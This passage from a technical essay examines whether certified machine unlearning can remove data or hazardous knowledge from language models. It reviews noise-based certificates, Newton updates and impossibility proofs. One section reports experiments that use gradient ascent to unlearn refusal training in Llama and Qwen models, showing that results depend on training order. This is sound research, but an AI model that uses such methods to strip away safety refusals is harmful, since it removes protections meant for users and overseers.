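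Neel and colleagues also considered an attacker who sees the model both before and after a deletion. Their method adds fresh noise to each published model, so comparing the two versions reveals little about the deleted example. The original Newton method adds no new noise at removal, so it lacks this protection. Benarroch and colleagues, among others, avoid the problem by assuming that the developer withdraws the old version. A developer who has released a model's weights for download can't withdraw them. The old copies also keep any hazardous knowledge the developer meant to remove, and a certificate for the new version doesn't cover them.

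### How many documents the proofs allow

Sekhari and colleagues studied deletion capacity, the number of examples a developer can remove before accuracy on new data drops. They used a single Newton step followed by noise. Unlike Guo and colleagues, they tracked how the error depends on the number of weights.

Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Machine Unlearning Under High Dimensional Regime*, argue that many of these bounds become useless when there are about as many weights as examples, because the bounds grow without limit as the numbers of weights and examples increase together. Pretraining meets this condition if the developer deletes whole documents. Olmo 3 has 32 billion weights, or about six for every document if documents are 1,000 tokens long.

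In that setting, the error shrinks like 1/√n after one Newton step and like 1/n after two. The noise Zou and colleagues use changes a typical prediction by about √p/ε times the error, where p is the number of weights. If p grows in proportion to n, this change doesn't shrink as n grows when they take one step, but it shrinks like 1/√n when they take two. They proved that two steps are enough to remove a fixed number of examples. Their case that one step isn't enough rests partly on simulations, because they didn't prove that the error is as large as their upper bound.

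The saving in computation was also fairly modest. Fully retraining their models with Newton's method took 4 to 20 steps, so they estimate that taking one or two steps instead reduces computation by 50% to 90%.

Their proof covers forget sets that grow more slowly than the cube root of n. If n is 5.5 billion documents, that limit is about 1,800 documents, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. By their formula, removing 100 documents would take three Newton steps and removing 1,000 would take six. Beyond the cube root, the original weights are too far from the retrained ones for Newton's method to converge quickly. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* needs only one step but covers forget sets only up to about the fourth root of n, or about 270 documents here.

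These figures assume a linear model, so they give only a rough idea of the scale for a language model. They also reflect the limits of current proofs, and better proofs might allow more removals. Still, a government that wanted to remove a subject such as virology would need to have far more than 1,800 documents removed.

### Many requests in a row

*Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (October 2026) considers deletion requests that arrive over time and an observer who keeps every version of the model that the developer releases. By combining the versions, the observer can learn more than any single one reveals. If the developer adds independent noise each time, protecting a long series of M deletions requires about M/5 times the noise variance of a single release, or about 200 times for 1,000 deletions. The paper instead keeps the old noise and adds a little more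 at each release, which brings the worst-case variance back to about the level of a single release. The proof requires a convex loss, a number of weights that stays fixed as the data grows, and a limit on the total number of deletions, after which the developer switches to exact retraining.

Benarroch and colleagues instead change the reference model. The usual reference is trained without any of the deleted data, so it moves further from the original model with every request. Their reference is the model the same procedure would have produced if the latest group of deleted examples had never been in the training data, with all earlier deletions carried out as before. For smooth, strongly convex losses with known constants, this keeps the drop in performance bounded however many requests arrive, and each request takes the same number of gradient steps. They tested it with logistic regression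 on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters grouped by writer.

The developer gets a separate certificate for each group, and the certificates don't combine into a guarantee that the model resembles one trained without any of the groups. The method also assumes that people make their requests independently. When one deletion leads to another, as when all the members of an organisation leave together, the developer has to certify those deletions jointly. Requests to remove documents about the same pathogen would hardly be independent, so a regulator would probably need one certificate for the whole collection, which brings back the problem of a large forget set.

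### Certifying only the last layer

Developers usually apply the original certificate to deep learning by excluding most of the network from it. They take an already trained network, freeze its weights, and use it to turn each image or text into a list of numbers called features. They then train a linear classifier on the features. With the network frozen, the classifier's loss is convex and the whole proof applies to it.

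Guo and colleagues tried this on a million photographs from LSUN, a dataset of scenes in ten categories. The frozen network had learned from a billion Instagram images. An ordinary linear classifier on its features was 88.6% accurate. Supporting more than 10,000 removals before retraining reduced accuracy to 83.3%, which increased errors by almost half. Each removal took 0.48 seconds, while retraining the classifier took 124 seconds.

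In another experiment, classifiers sorted film reviews into positive and negative using features from the language model RoBERTa. The ordinary classifier reached 89.0% accuracy, and again a small loss of accuracy allowed many removals. Each removal took 0.07 seconds, while retraining took 61.5 seconds.

Both tests assume that nobody will ask to remove data from the frozen network, because it was trained on public data. If the training data is private, the developer can train the network with differential privacy and certify removal only for the linear layer on top. The total ε is then the sum of the ε for private training and the ε for removal.

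Guo and colleagues tested this on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, with enough protection for ten removals. At an ε of about 0.1, training the entire network privately gave 22.7% accuracy, while a private network with a certified linear layer reached 71.2%. The linear layer needs much less noise and can partly correct for the noisy features below it. A removal took 0.27 seconds, compared with more than an hour and a half to retrain the network.

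Private training covers the lower layers, but the developer has to choose it before pretraining, and its protection weakens with each document added to the forget set. Private training also limits what the model learns from any one document, whereas hazardous knowledge may come from many documents that each contribute a little.

The certificate doesn't cover the lower layers of an ordinary frozen network. If one of the film reviews had also been in RoBERTa's pretraining text, removing it from the classifier would not have changed its influence on RoBERTa. For hazardous knowledge, a regulator would want to remove the public text that was treated as safe to keep in these tests.

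A language model also ends in a linear layer, which turns features into a score for each possible next token. If the layers below are frozen, the final layer's loss is convex too, so a developer could in principle certify the removal of a paper on a dangerous virus from that layer. But the lower layers would still produce the features they had learned from the paper, and anyone with the weights could train a new final layer to use them.

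## Can removal be certified without convexity?

A developer can certify removal for a non-convex loss by adding enough random noise to hide every difference between the original model and a retrained one. Nobody can reliably predict what weights retraining a deep network would produce, so this noise must hide far more than the small error of a Newton update.

*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) proves a removal guarantee for a method called noisy fine-tuning. The guarantee assumes nothing about the loss or the algorithm that trained the model.

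### Noisy fine-tuning

The developer treats the model's weights as one long vector x and clips it, which means scaling it down to a chosen length C₀ if it is longer than that. The developer then takes T training steps on the retain set. Each step computes the gradient g on a batch of retained examples, clips it to length C₁, and replaces x with

x − η(g + λx) + noise.

Here η is the step size, and the term λx is weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. The developer draws fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ at every step. After these steps, the developer fine-tunes the model on the retain set, without clipping or noise, to restore its accuracy.

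The proof compares two models put through the same procedure, one trained on all the data and the other on the retain set alone. After clipping, the models are at most 2C₀ apart. Every later step uses only retained data, so the forget set's entire influence lies in that gap.

With a convex loss, suitably small gradient steps never push the two models further apart. With a non-convex loss they can push them apart, but clipping limits each gradient's length to C₁, so one step widens the gap by at most 2ηC₁. Weight decay multiplies the gap by 1 − ηλ, and the noise hides part of the remaining gap.

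Hiding the gap a little at a time reduces the total privacy loss, because the loss from hiding a distance grows with the square of that distance. At the same noise level, hiding a distance of 1 in a single step loses 1 unit of privacy, while hiding a tenth of it in each of ten steps loses 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 units.

### What the noise has to cover

Without weight decay, the guarantee holds if

σ² = 9 log(1/δ) × (C₀ + ηC₁T)² / (ε²T).

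The term C₀ accounts for the noise needed to hide the original model. Spreading that noise over more steps reduces the amount needed at each step, because the whole expression is divided by T. The term ηC₁T accounts for the gradients, and it grows with T because they might push the two models further apart at every step. The noise per step is lowest when the two terms are equal, at T = C₀/(ηC₁).

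With C₀ = 1, C₁ = 1 and η = 0.001, the best choice is 1,000 steps. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, each step needs noise with σ of about 0.64. Output perturbation, in which the developer clips the model and adds all the noise at once, would need a σ of 9.7.

But the noise from 1,000 steps accumulates to a standard deviation of about 20 per weight, twice what it would be if all the noise were added at once. By the formula, the accumulated noise in each weight at this ε and δ is always about ten times C₀ + ηC₁T, the greatest possible length of the clipped model and all the gradient steps together. Whatever the model keeps or learns during the noisy phase is therefore small next to the noise.

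Weight decay reduces the first cost much faster. When ηλ is between ½ and 1, the formula becomes

σ² = 72ηλ log(1/δ) × (C₀(1 − ηλ)^T + C₁/λ)² / ε².

The noise needed to hide the original model now falls exponentially with the number of steps, and the noise needed to hide the gradients stops growing. But every step removes at least half of each weight, including what the model learned from the retain set.

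Koloskova and colleagues also proved a guarantee for a version that clips the whole model after every step and then adds the noise. In that version, each step multiplies δ by a fixed factor below one.

None of these formulas includes the size of the forget set, so the developer could remove one document or a million with the same noise. The convex proofs in high dimensions, by contrast, allow only small forget sets. The size doesn't matter here because the noise hides nearly all the information in the original weights, whichever documents it came from.

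### A different standard of comparison

The certificate compares the unlearned model with the output of a reference algorithm, not with an ordinary retrained model. The reference algorithm trains on the retain set, clips the result, and then runs the same noisy steps used for unlearning. The developer never has to run this algorithm, because the proof only requires that it exist.

The certificate therefore does not guarantee that the unlearned model is accurate. If the noise ruins the unlearned model, it also ruins the reference model, and the two remain indistinguishable. Mu and Klabjan (2024) point out in *Rewind-to-Delete* that a procedure satisfies the definition perfectly if it ignores the data and always draws its weights from the same normal distribution.

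The ordinary fine-tuning at the end doesn't weaken the guarantee, since it uses only the retain set. It can use any optimiser, but the noisy steps must use plain stochastic gradient descent because the proof doesn't cover optimisers that carry information over from earlier steps.

### Small networks, large forget sets

Koloskova and colleagues tested the method on two image classifiers, one with about 4,000 weights for the MNIST digits and one with about 20,000 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. They removed a random 10% of the training data at a stated ε of 1 and δ of 10⁻⁵. The noisy phase took fewer than 100 steps, so the later fine-tuning used nearly all the computation.

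The table gives the number of epochs, or passes through the data, that each method needed to reach a given accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Accuracy | Retraining | Output perturbation, then fine-tuning | Clipped gradients | Clipped model | Saving with clipped gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 33% |
| 35% | 11 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 45% |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 | 10 | 44% |
| 45% | 23 | 17 | 16 | 17 | 30% |
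| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 | 24 | 23% |

The table covers accuracies only up to 50%, which is low for CIFAR-10. The advantage over retraining also shrinks as the compute budget grows, and Koloskova and colleagues accept that retraining may be better for a developer who has enough compute.

In a second test, they froze a ResNet-18, a standard image network trained on public photographs, and trained a small three-layer network on top of it. On CIFAR-10, their method reached 85% accuracy in 9 epochs, about 10% faster than retraining the top layers. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, it reached 60% in 32 epochs, compared with 34 for retraining. The three top layers make the loss non-convex, but the certificate still doesn't cover the frozen network.

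They also trained the top layers with differential privacy. On CIFAR-100, accuracy never exceeded 20%, even with a much weaker guarantee (ε = 50) and a forget set of only 0.5% of the data, because the noise has to grow with the size of the forget set.

The noise levels that Koloskova and colleagues list for clipped gradients appear too low for ε = 1. In the CIFAR-10 run with a budget of one epoch, they clipped the model to length 0.1 and took a single noisy step with η = 0.001, λ = 200 and C₁ = 100. Before the noise, the two models in the proof could be 0.36 apart. Their formula for output perturbation would require a σ of about 1.7 to hide that distance, but they list 0.25. A σ of 0.25 gives an ε of about 6.6, which lets the unlearned model pass a test over 700 times as often as the reference, instead of 2.7 times. Several of their other settings fall short by the same proportion. Unless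 the listed values are wrong, the savings in the table come with a much weaker guarantee than the one stated.

It is also unclear how much of the original model survived. In one CIFAR-10 run, accuracy fell almost to zero during 30 noisy steps, but within about one epoch of ordinary fine-tuning it overtook that of a model retrained from scratch. Koloskova and colleagues conclude that the network had kept useful information.

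The settings make this hard to believe. Clipping reduced the model's weights to length 20, and each step then halved them. After 30 steps, the remainder of the original weights had a length of about 0.00000002. The gradient steps together could contribute at most 0.2, while the accumulated noise had a length of about 41, so the network was close to random when fine-tuning began. Its head start may have come from the scale of those random weights, or from settings that suited the computing budget.

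### How the noise grows with the model

The length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights. At σ = 0.25, the value in that run, one step adds a noise vector with a length of

0.25 × √20,000 ≈ 35

for the CIFAR-10 network, and

0.25 × √7,000,000,000 ≈ 21,000

for a language model with 7 billion weights. In both cases, the gradient part of the step can be no longer than 0.1.

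This comparison holds σ, the clipping limits, step size, weight decay, number of steps, ε and δ fixed. A developer would not keep them all the same, because a larger model's weight vector has a larger norm. If the language model's weights are typically about 0.02 in size, the norm is about 1,700. Clipping it to 20 would make every weight about 84 times smaller before any noise was added. Raising that limit, C₀, to 1,700 would keep the weights intact, but the developer would then need more noise to hide them.

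Comparing the noise with the clipped model doesn't require choosing a value for C₀. Without weight decay, at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the accumulated noise in each weight is at least ten times C₀. The whole noise vector is then at least 1,400 times as long as the clipped model if the model has 20,000 weights, and at least 850,000 times as long if it has 7 billion.

The length of the noise vector doesn't directly determine how much accuracy is lost, because large networks can tolerate changes in many directions. Still, Koloskova and colleagues name the number of weights as a limitation of their method.

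### Training with noise from the start

Another approach is to add noise throughout the original training. *Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2022) and *Langevin Unlearning* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analyse this kind of training. The second title refers to Langevin dynamics, which describes how a particle moves under a force and random collisions.

In the version by Chien and colleagues, the developer adds noise at every step and keeps the weights inside a ball of fixed radius. They prove that, even for a non-convex loss, the distribution of the weights converges to a single limit that depends on the training data but not on the starting weights.

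Noisy training solves the problem of having many minima. Retraining can still end at different weights, but they all come from one distribution, which can serve as the standard of comparison. To remove data, the developer continues the same noisy training on the retain set, which moves the distribution towards the one that retraining would have produced. The remaining ε shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. Removal also starts close to its target if the dataset is large, since a few examples hardly change the distribution.

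The proof requires a smooth loss, with a known limit L on how fast the gradient can change as the weights move. It also requires a limit on the length of the gradients, which clipping can provide. A further condition, a log-Sobolev inequality, governs how quickly the distribution settles.

Chien and colleagues prove that this last condition holds for noisy training in a ball, but the constant they obtain can be enormous. Suppose the ball's radius is ten times the standard deviation of the noise that each weight receives in one step. The constant then contains a factor of e^400, and the guaranteed reduction in ε at each step is less than one part in 10¹⁷⁰. The actual reduction may be far faster, but a certificate can only rely on the rate that has been proven. Chien and colleagues say that the non-convex bound is "not tight enough to be applied in practice".

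The experiments therefore used logistic regression, where the loss is strongly convex. A single noisy step was enough to remove one example and left the model about as accurate as a retrained one, which took 10,000 steps. Removing 100 examples at once took up to about 2,500 steps.

According to Koloskova and colleagues, Chourasia and Shah require a smooth loss with a known upper limit on its value. Their definition of deletion is also weaker in some ways. Chien and colleagues note that it doesn't compare the result with retraining, and that it bounds the difference between the two distributions it does compare in only one direction.

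To use either method on a language model, a developer would have to add the noise during pretraining, so neither can certify removal from a model trained without it.

### Rewinding the training

Mu and Klabjan's method needs no noise during the training steps. The developer trains with ordinary gradient descent and saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, K steps before the end. To remove data, the developer returns to the checkpoint, takes K steps on the retain set, and adds noise once to the final weights. A developer who saved no checkpoint can compute one by solving for each earlier set of weights in turn.

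The reference is a model trained from the same starting weights on the retain set, with the same kind of noise added at the end. Gradient descent on the full dataset involves no randomness, so fixing the starting weights makes the retrained model a single set of weights again. This reference is much closer to plain retraining than the one for noisy fine-tuning is.

The difficulty is to bound how far apart the two training runs can drift. If the developer removes m of n examples and no gradient is longer than G, the required noise is

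σ = 2mG × h(K) × √(2 log(1.25/δ)) / (Lnε),

where h(K) = ((1 + ηLn/(n − m))^(T−K) − 1) × (1 + ηL)^K.

The first factor of h covers the steps before the checkpoint, when the original run uses the forget set and the reference run doesn't. The second covers the steps after it, when both runs use the same data but a non-convex loss can still multiply the distance between them by up to 1 + ηL at every step.

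Rewinding therefore reduces the required noise substantially only if the developer redoes most of the training. With 1,000 training steps, ηL = 0.01, and a forget set of 1% of the data, redoing the last half of the training reduces the noise by only about 5%. Redoing 90% reduces it by 42%, and redoing 99% reduces it by 91%. If ηL is 0.1 instead, h(0) is more than 10⁴¹.

Mu and Klabjan tested the method on a small network that predicts whether a patient will stay in hospital for more than a week, and on a ResNet-18 that classifies photographs of 100 celebrities as male or female. They removed 1–2% of the data by taking out all the records of some patients or all the photographs of some celebrities, which is more realistic than removing random examples.

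On the hospital data, the accuracy score, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification, hardly changed. On the photographs, redoing 74% of the training and adding noise with σ = 0.01 lowered the score from 0.984 to 0.953, while full retraining without noise kept it at 0.984.

These tests don't quite meet the theorem's conditions. Mu and Klabjan used large batches instead of the full dataset, and they estimated L and G by sampling, which can miss the worst case. For the main results, they also set the noise level to 0.01 for every method instead of using the amount the formula requires. The standard ResNet-18 isn't smooth because it uses ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero, so it has no finite L.

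### Adding noise to one block at a time

In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) tried noisy fine-tuning on larger networks, including ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer with about 5.5 million weights. ViT-Tiny's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20% during the noisy steps, and another 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning did not restore it.

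In the proof by Koloskova and colleagues, the noise per step has a minimum that no number of extra steps can lower. A different proof might allow less noise.

The remedy is to divide the space of weights into k blocks and add noise to one block at a time while freezing the others, until every block has received noise. Each affected weight still gets the same amount of noise, but with four equal blocks the noise vector in each step is only half as long as it would be if the developer added noise to all the weights at once. The guarantee covers the sum of the blocks' privacy losses, so each block is allowed only a share of the total. The developer can't save effort by leaving some blocks permanently frozen, because the forget set may have influenced all of them.

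The second change concerns the initial gap between the two models, which Koloskova and colleagues assume could be as large as 2C₀, the full width of the ball. For convex losses, *Certified Machine Unlearning via Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that starting from the full width gives a guarantee too weak to show any saving over retraining. The paper proved a much smaller bound by tracking how far apart two training runs can drift. With this bound, its method needed only 2–10% of the gradient computations of earlier methods.

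Dolgova and Stich argue that no guarantee covering every possible starting model can be both accurate and faster than retraining. They too replace the full width with a smaller distance. No general bound of this kind is available for deep networks, so they estimate the distance by experiment. They trained ten pairs of models, using the same starting weights and the same order of examples within each pair. One model in each pair was trained on the full data and the other on the data with part of it replaced. They then measured the distance between the two trained models in each pair and took a cautious value from the ten results.

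With both changes, ViT-Tiny recovered to almost 90% accuracy at ε = 50. In a test on MNIST, a network with 4.4 million weights had to forget every image of one digit at ε = 75. Its test accuracy was 14% after ordinary noisy fine-tuning, 88% after the block method, and 89% after retraining.

These values of ε are far too large to guarantee much. Even ε = 30, the smallest value reported for ViT-Tiny, lets the unlearned model pass a test up to 10¹³ times as often as the reference. For ResNet-18, ε was 165,000. In one experiment on that network, the block method took less than a minute, compared with 46 minutes for retraining, and reached 83% accuracy instead of 86%. This is useful evidence that the method preserves accuracy, although the certificate rules out practically nothing.

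The certificate also holds only if the estimated distance is right. Dolgova and Stich state this condition and show that a developer can recalculate ε later without repeating the removal. By their formula, if the true distance is twice the estimate, an ε of 50 becomes about 140.

Ten pairs can't show that larger distances are rare. If one pair in ten would exceed the estimate, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten measured pairs does. To match a δ of 10⁻⁵, the developer would need to show that the estimate fails for fewer than one pair in 100,000. Doing this with 95% confidence by measurement alone would take about 300,000 pairs. A proof could replace the measurements, but the known bounds for non-convex losses cover only special cases, such as smooth losses and some shallow networks.

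The largest network in any of these experiments is ResNet-18, with about 11 million weights. A language model with 7 billion weights is over 600 times larger, and at the same σ its noise vector would be about 25 times longer. Koloskova and colleagues, Mu and Klabjan, and Dolgova and Stich all worked with images or hospital records rather than text. Dolgova and Stich also started ViT-Tiny from publicly pretrained weights, and the retrained model they compared it with started from the same weights, so the certificate covers the CIFAR-10 photographs but not the pretraining data.

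The developer would have to pretrain a language model from scratch many times to estimate the distance for documents in its pretraining text. Ten pairs would take 20 full training runs, although the certificate was meant to avoid even one. The developer could measure smaller models and extrapolate, but the certificate would then depend on the extrapolation being right.

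## Can a certificate hold when the training history is unknown?

A removal certificate requires a proof that the unlearned model is close to what retraining would have produced. Such a proof can exist without anyone retraining the model, so the cost of retraining a language model doesn't by itself rule out a certificate.

Dolgova and Stich give an example of such a proof for a smooth, strongly convex loss. The proof compares two training runs with the same starting weights and the same order of examples, except that one run uses the forget set and the other has retained examples in its place. Each step on a shared example shrinks the gap between their weights by a fixed factor. Each step on a differing example adds at most 2αL, where α is the step size and L is the length of the longest gradient. If the factor is 0.99, α is 0.1, L is 1 and one step in every thousand differs, the gap never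 exceeds about 0.2. Nobody has to carry out the second run, but the proof depends on the loss, the step size and how often the forget set appeared in training.

A developer who can't retrain the model loses the most direct check on the proof, which is to compare the model with a retrained one. Retraining is also the fallback that Guo and colleagues rely on when the removal budget runs out. Without it, the developer would have to refuse further requests, accept a weaker guarantee or withdraw the model.

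A company that downloads somebody else's model usually gets the weights, but not the training text, the order of the training stages or the settings. To certify removal, it would need a training-agnostic guarantee, one that holds whatever algorithm trained the model. Noisy fine-tuning has such a guarantee, but it is less useful than it seems.

### A guarantee for every training algorithm

In *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, Gunn (2026) proves that an unlearning method certified for every possible training algorithm must produce nearly the same result from a model whose weights are all zero as from the trained model.

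In Gunn's set-up, the unlearning method U receives the trained model, the whole training set S and the forget set D. Each training algorithm may have its own reference algorithm, which receives only the retain set.

The proof uses a contrived training algorithm, B, and an example x* that is not in S. If x* is in the training data, B ignores everything else and outputs the dummy model. Otherwise, B trains normally, using any algorithm A. Nobody would use B, but a guarantee for every training algorithm has to cover it.

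Now suppose that B trains on S and the developer removes D. Since x* is absent, B has produced the normal trained model, A(S). Suppose instead that B trains on S plus x*, and the developer removes both D and x*. This time B has produced the dummy. The retain set is the same in both cases, namely S without D, so the reference algorithm for B has the same output in both. The unlearned model has to be indistinguishable from that output each time:

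U(A(S), S, D) ≈ reference(S without D) ≈ U(dummy, S plus x*, D plus x*).

The two ends of this chain are therefore almost indistinguishable, although the model on the right had learned nothing. If U reliably turns a trained model into a good unlearned one, it also turns a list of zeros into a good model, so U is a training procedure.

The chain uses the guarantee twice, which doubles ε. Suppose that ε is 1, δ is negligible, and U produces a bad model 1% of the time when it starts from the trained one. When U starts from the dummy, it produces a bad model at most 7.4% of the time. At ε = 50, the same calculation gives no limit. Gunn's argument therefore does not rule out a method with such a large ε, but only because the method's certificate guarantees almost nothing.

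Noisy fine-tuning doesn't contradict the proposition, because nobody has proved that the model it produces is accurate. Gunn describes certified methods of this kind as "essentially re-training in disguise". The CIFAR-10 settings that Koloskova and colleagues published fit this description, because they left almost nothing of the original weights.

Knowing something about the training helps, but access to the retain set doesn't, since U already has all the data. The argument doesn't apply to the certificate of Guo and colleagues, because it covers only algorithms that minimise a known convex loss, and B is not one of them. Nor would the argument apply to a guarantee for some broader family, such as all training by gradient steps of limited size, provided that no algorithm in the family can behave like B.

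### A guarantee from every starting point

Gunn's proposition is about what the method produces, and Dolgova and Stich make a similar argument about how long it takes. They consider the guarantee behind noisy fine-tuning, under which any two starting models lead to (ε, δ)-indistinguishable results after T steps, where T is fixed in advance.

One of the starting models can be the trained model and the other can be a set of random weights. Say that a run fails if the final model's accuracy is below some chosen level. The failed models form a set, and the definition of indistinguishability applies to every set, so

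Pr[failure from random weights] ≤ e^ε · Pr[failure from the trained model] + 2δ.

The definition already gives this bound with a single δ, and the published proof allows for a second one.

Suppose ε is 1, δ is negligible and unlearning fails 1% of the time. Then the same T steps turn random weights into an accurate model at least 97% of the time. Training random weights on the retain set is retraining, so T cannot be far smaller than the number of steps that retraining needs.

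A researcher can check any reported saving by running the same unlearning procedure from random weights. If it does just as well, the original model contributed nothing, and the saving must have come from better training settings.

Dolgova and Stich call their result a tension, not a strict impossibility. Retraining might reach 97% reliability much sooner than 99%, in which case there would be no contradiction. The argument also weakens as ε grows. With a 1% failure rate, the bound reaches 100% at an ε of about 4.6, and the values in their ViT-Tiny tests were 30 or more.

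Fixing T in advance also matters. For a strongly convex loss, a developer can keep taking steps until the gradient on the retain set is very small, then add noise. The small gradient proves that the weights are near the minimum, wherever they started. This certificate is training-agnostic, but a good starting model saves time because it needs fewer steps. A language model has no comparable stopping rule because its loss has many minima.

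The block-wise method's remedy doesn't help someone who can't retrain, because it relies on a distance measured by training pairs of models.

### The same data in a different order

Many methods used on language models are much simpler. Local unlearning uses only gradients computed on the forget set. The most basic version, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step to raise the loss on the forget set. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) shows that the outcome of local unlearning depends on the order in which the model learned its data.

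They prove this for linear regression with more weights than examples. One model trains on dataset A and then B, and another trains on B and then A. At each stage, a penalty keeps the weights close to those from the previous stage. Many different sets of weights fit the data about equally well, so the order influences which one the model ends up with.

Let Δ₀ be the difference between the two models' weights before unlearning. Gradient ascent pushes both models away from the same answers, so the answers cancel when one update is subtracted from the other. After t steps the difference is

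Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀, where M = (2η/k) XᵀX.

Here I is the identity matrix, X is the table of the k inputs in the forget set, and η is the step size. Any part of the difference that affects predictions on the forget set grows exponentially, while the rest stays the same. Yu and colleagues prove that such a part exists when the data come from continuous distributions, and that the growth also appears in predictions on new inputs. As the two models move apart, they can't both stay close to the same retrained model.

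For example, suppose two models' predictions for a forgotten example are too high by 0.10 and 0.11, and each step multiplies the error by 1.1. After 50 steps the errors are about 11.7 and 12.9, so the gap has grown from 0.01 to more than 1. By then both models are useless. Gradient ascent ruins any model if it runs for long enough, whatever the training order, so we can learn little from the theorem about the short runs that people use in practice.

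Yu and colleagues therefore tested short runs on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model in four stages: instruction following, facts about invented authors, school mathematics, and refusal of unsafe requests. The first three stages always came in that order, but the refusal stage could come first, second, third or last. They then applied unlearning to remove the refusals, using one pass through the refusal data. Refusals gave the researchers a behaviour to track, though nobody concerned with safety would want to remove them.

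A model retrained without the refusal stage would always go through the same three stages in the same order. All four versions of a model therefore had the same target, which a successful method should have reached from each of them. The table gives the change in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after gradient ascent. Positive numbers are gains.

| Model | Refusals first | Refusals second | Refusals third | Refusals last |
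|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | +38.7% | −7.9% | 0% | +0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5.2% | −9.1% | −14.3% | −2.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | +12.1% | +19.3% | +18.7% | +36.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | +1.8% | −0.6% | −18.1% | −55.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | +5.9% | −7.5% | −22.5% | +0.7% |

For every model except Llama 3.1 8B, the changes differ by more than 20% between orders. No order is reliably best, since learning refusals last gave the best result for Llama 2 13B and the worst for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Results also depended on the order for two other local methods, NPO and SimNPO, which limit the strength of each step.

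In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, refusals were hardest to unlearn when the model had learned them last. In a separate test on Llama 3.2 3B, Yu and colleagues taught the model two wordings of an unsafe answer and then made it unlearn one. The other wording also became less likely for two of the six training orders but not for the remaining four, which checking only the unlearned wording would not have revealed.

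The experiments measured how far the models moved apart, not how far each was from a retrained model. Yu and colleagues also exclude methods that use the retain set, methods that prepare for removal during training, and certified procedures with greater access to the model or data. Their argument also would not apply to a method that took the training order into account.

### What the forget set leaves out

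The theorem of Yu and colleagues covers only gradient ascent, so a better method might still work with the same information. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) shows that for some models, no method can succeed given only the model and the forget set.

Their simplest example is a classifier that sets its cut-off at the smallest positive example on a line. Suppose one training set has positive examples at 3 and 4, and another has them at 3 and 10. Both produce a cut-off of 3. If the developer removes the example at 3, retraining moves the cut-off to 4 in the first case and to 10 in the second. But an unlearning method receives the same model and the same forget set in both cases, so it can't determine which cut-off is right.

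More generally, suppose N training sets produce the same model, but retraining after the same deletion gives a clearly different model for each. The removal method has the same output distribution in all N cases, so for at least one of the N retrained models, the probability that the method produces it is at most 1/N. If retraining produces that model almost every time, e^ε must be at least about N. With 1,000 such training sets, ε is at least about 6.9.

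The problem is even worse for some standard classifiers, such as the hard-margin support vector machine, a linear classifier that depends only on the few examples closest to its boundary. Radić and colleagues prove that no finite ε can cover every dataset for this classifier, even when the developer removes just one example. The proof assumes that the removal method leaves a model roughly unchanged when there is nothing to remove, which rules out methods that simply output noise.

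A model could avoid the problem by storing more information about its training data. If a cut-off classifier learns from 1,000 examples out of a million possible ones, the cut-off contains about 10 bits of information about them. To support the removal of up to 100 examples, the model would have to store roughly 1,000 bits, ignoring constants. This is awkward for privacy, because the model has to store more information about people so that their data can be removed later.

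It is an open question whether a language model's weights contain enough information for a developer to work out the retrained model. The model memorises some of its training text, but that doesn't mean its weights contain enough. Radić and colleagues name three other sources of the missing information: the retained data, records saved during training, or some substitute for the data.

### Substitute data

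*A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) proves a certificate for a developer who has lost the original data but has a surrogate dataset that resembles it.

Basaran and colleagues use a Newton update followed by noise. The update requires the Hessian on the retain set, which is unavailable, so they estimate it by calculating the Hessian on the surrogate data and subtracting the forget set's contribution.

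The noise has to cover the error this introduces. They measure the difference between the two data sources by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any event. It runs from 0 for identical sources to 1 for sources with nothing in common. If the datasets are the same size and the forget set is small, the distance between the updated weights and the retrained ones is at most about

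2γL/α³ × (m/n)² + 2βG/α² × (m/n) × TV.

Here m of the n examples are removed, TV is the total variation distance, and G is the length of the forget set's average gradient. L limits the length of any gradient, α and β are the lowest and highest curvature of the loss, and γ limits how fast the Hessian changes.

The first term is the ordinary error of a Newton step, which shrinks with the square of m/n. The second comes from using data other than the original and shrinks only in proportion to m/n. If every constant is 1, one example in 10,000 is removed, and the distance is 0.1, the second term is 1,000 times larger than the first. The developer then needs about 1,000 times as much noise as with the original data.

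The certificate is valid only if the developer knows the distance or an upper limit on it, but measuring the distance properly would require the lost data. Basaran and colleagues therefore estimate it, partly by training a second model on the surrogate data and comparing its predictions with the original model's. They acknowledge that this can weaken the guarantee. They tuned the constants in the formula, which also makes the certificate approximate.

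The main image tests used a linear classifier trained on features from a frozen network. On photographs of dog breeds, the classifier was 75.6% accurate after 10% of the data was removed using surrogate data, 75.7% when the removal used the original data, and 76.0% when the classifier was retrained instead. But the surrogate images came from the same collection as the originals, with a different mix of breeds. A company with no access to the original data might have to use much less similar data.

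For a language model, a large sample of web text might be a reasonable surrogate for the missing training data. But the method also requires a strongly convex loss and a model trained all the way to the minimum, so it still relies on knowing how the training went.

### Testing without a retrained model

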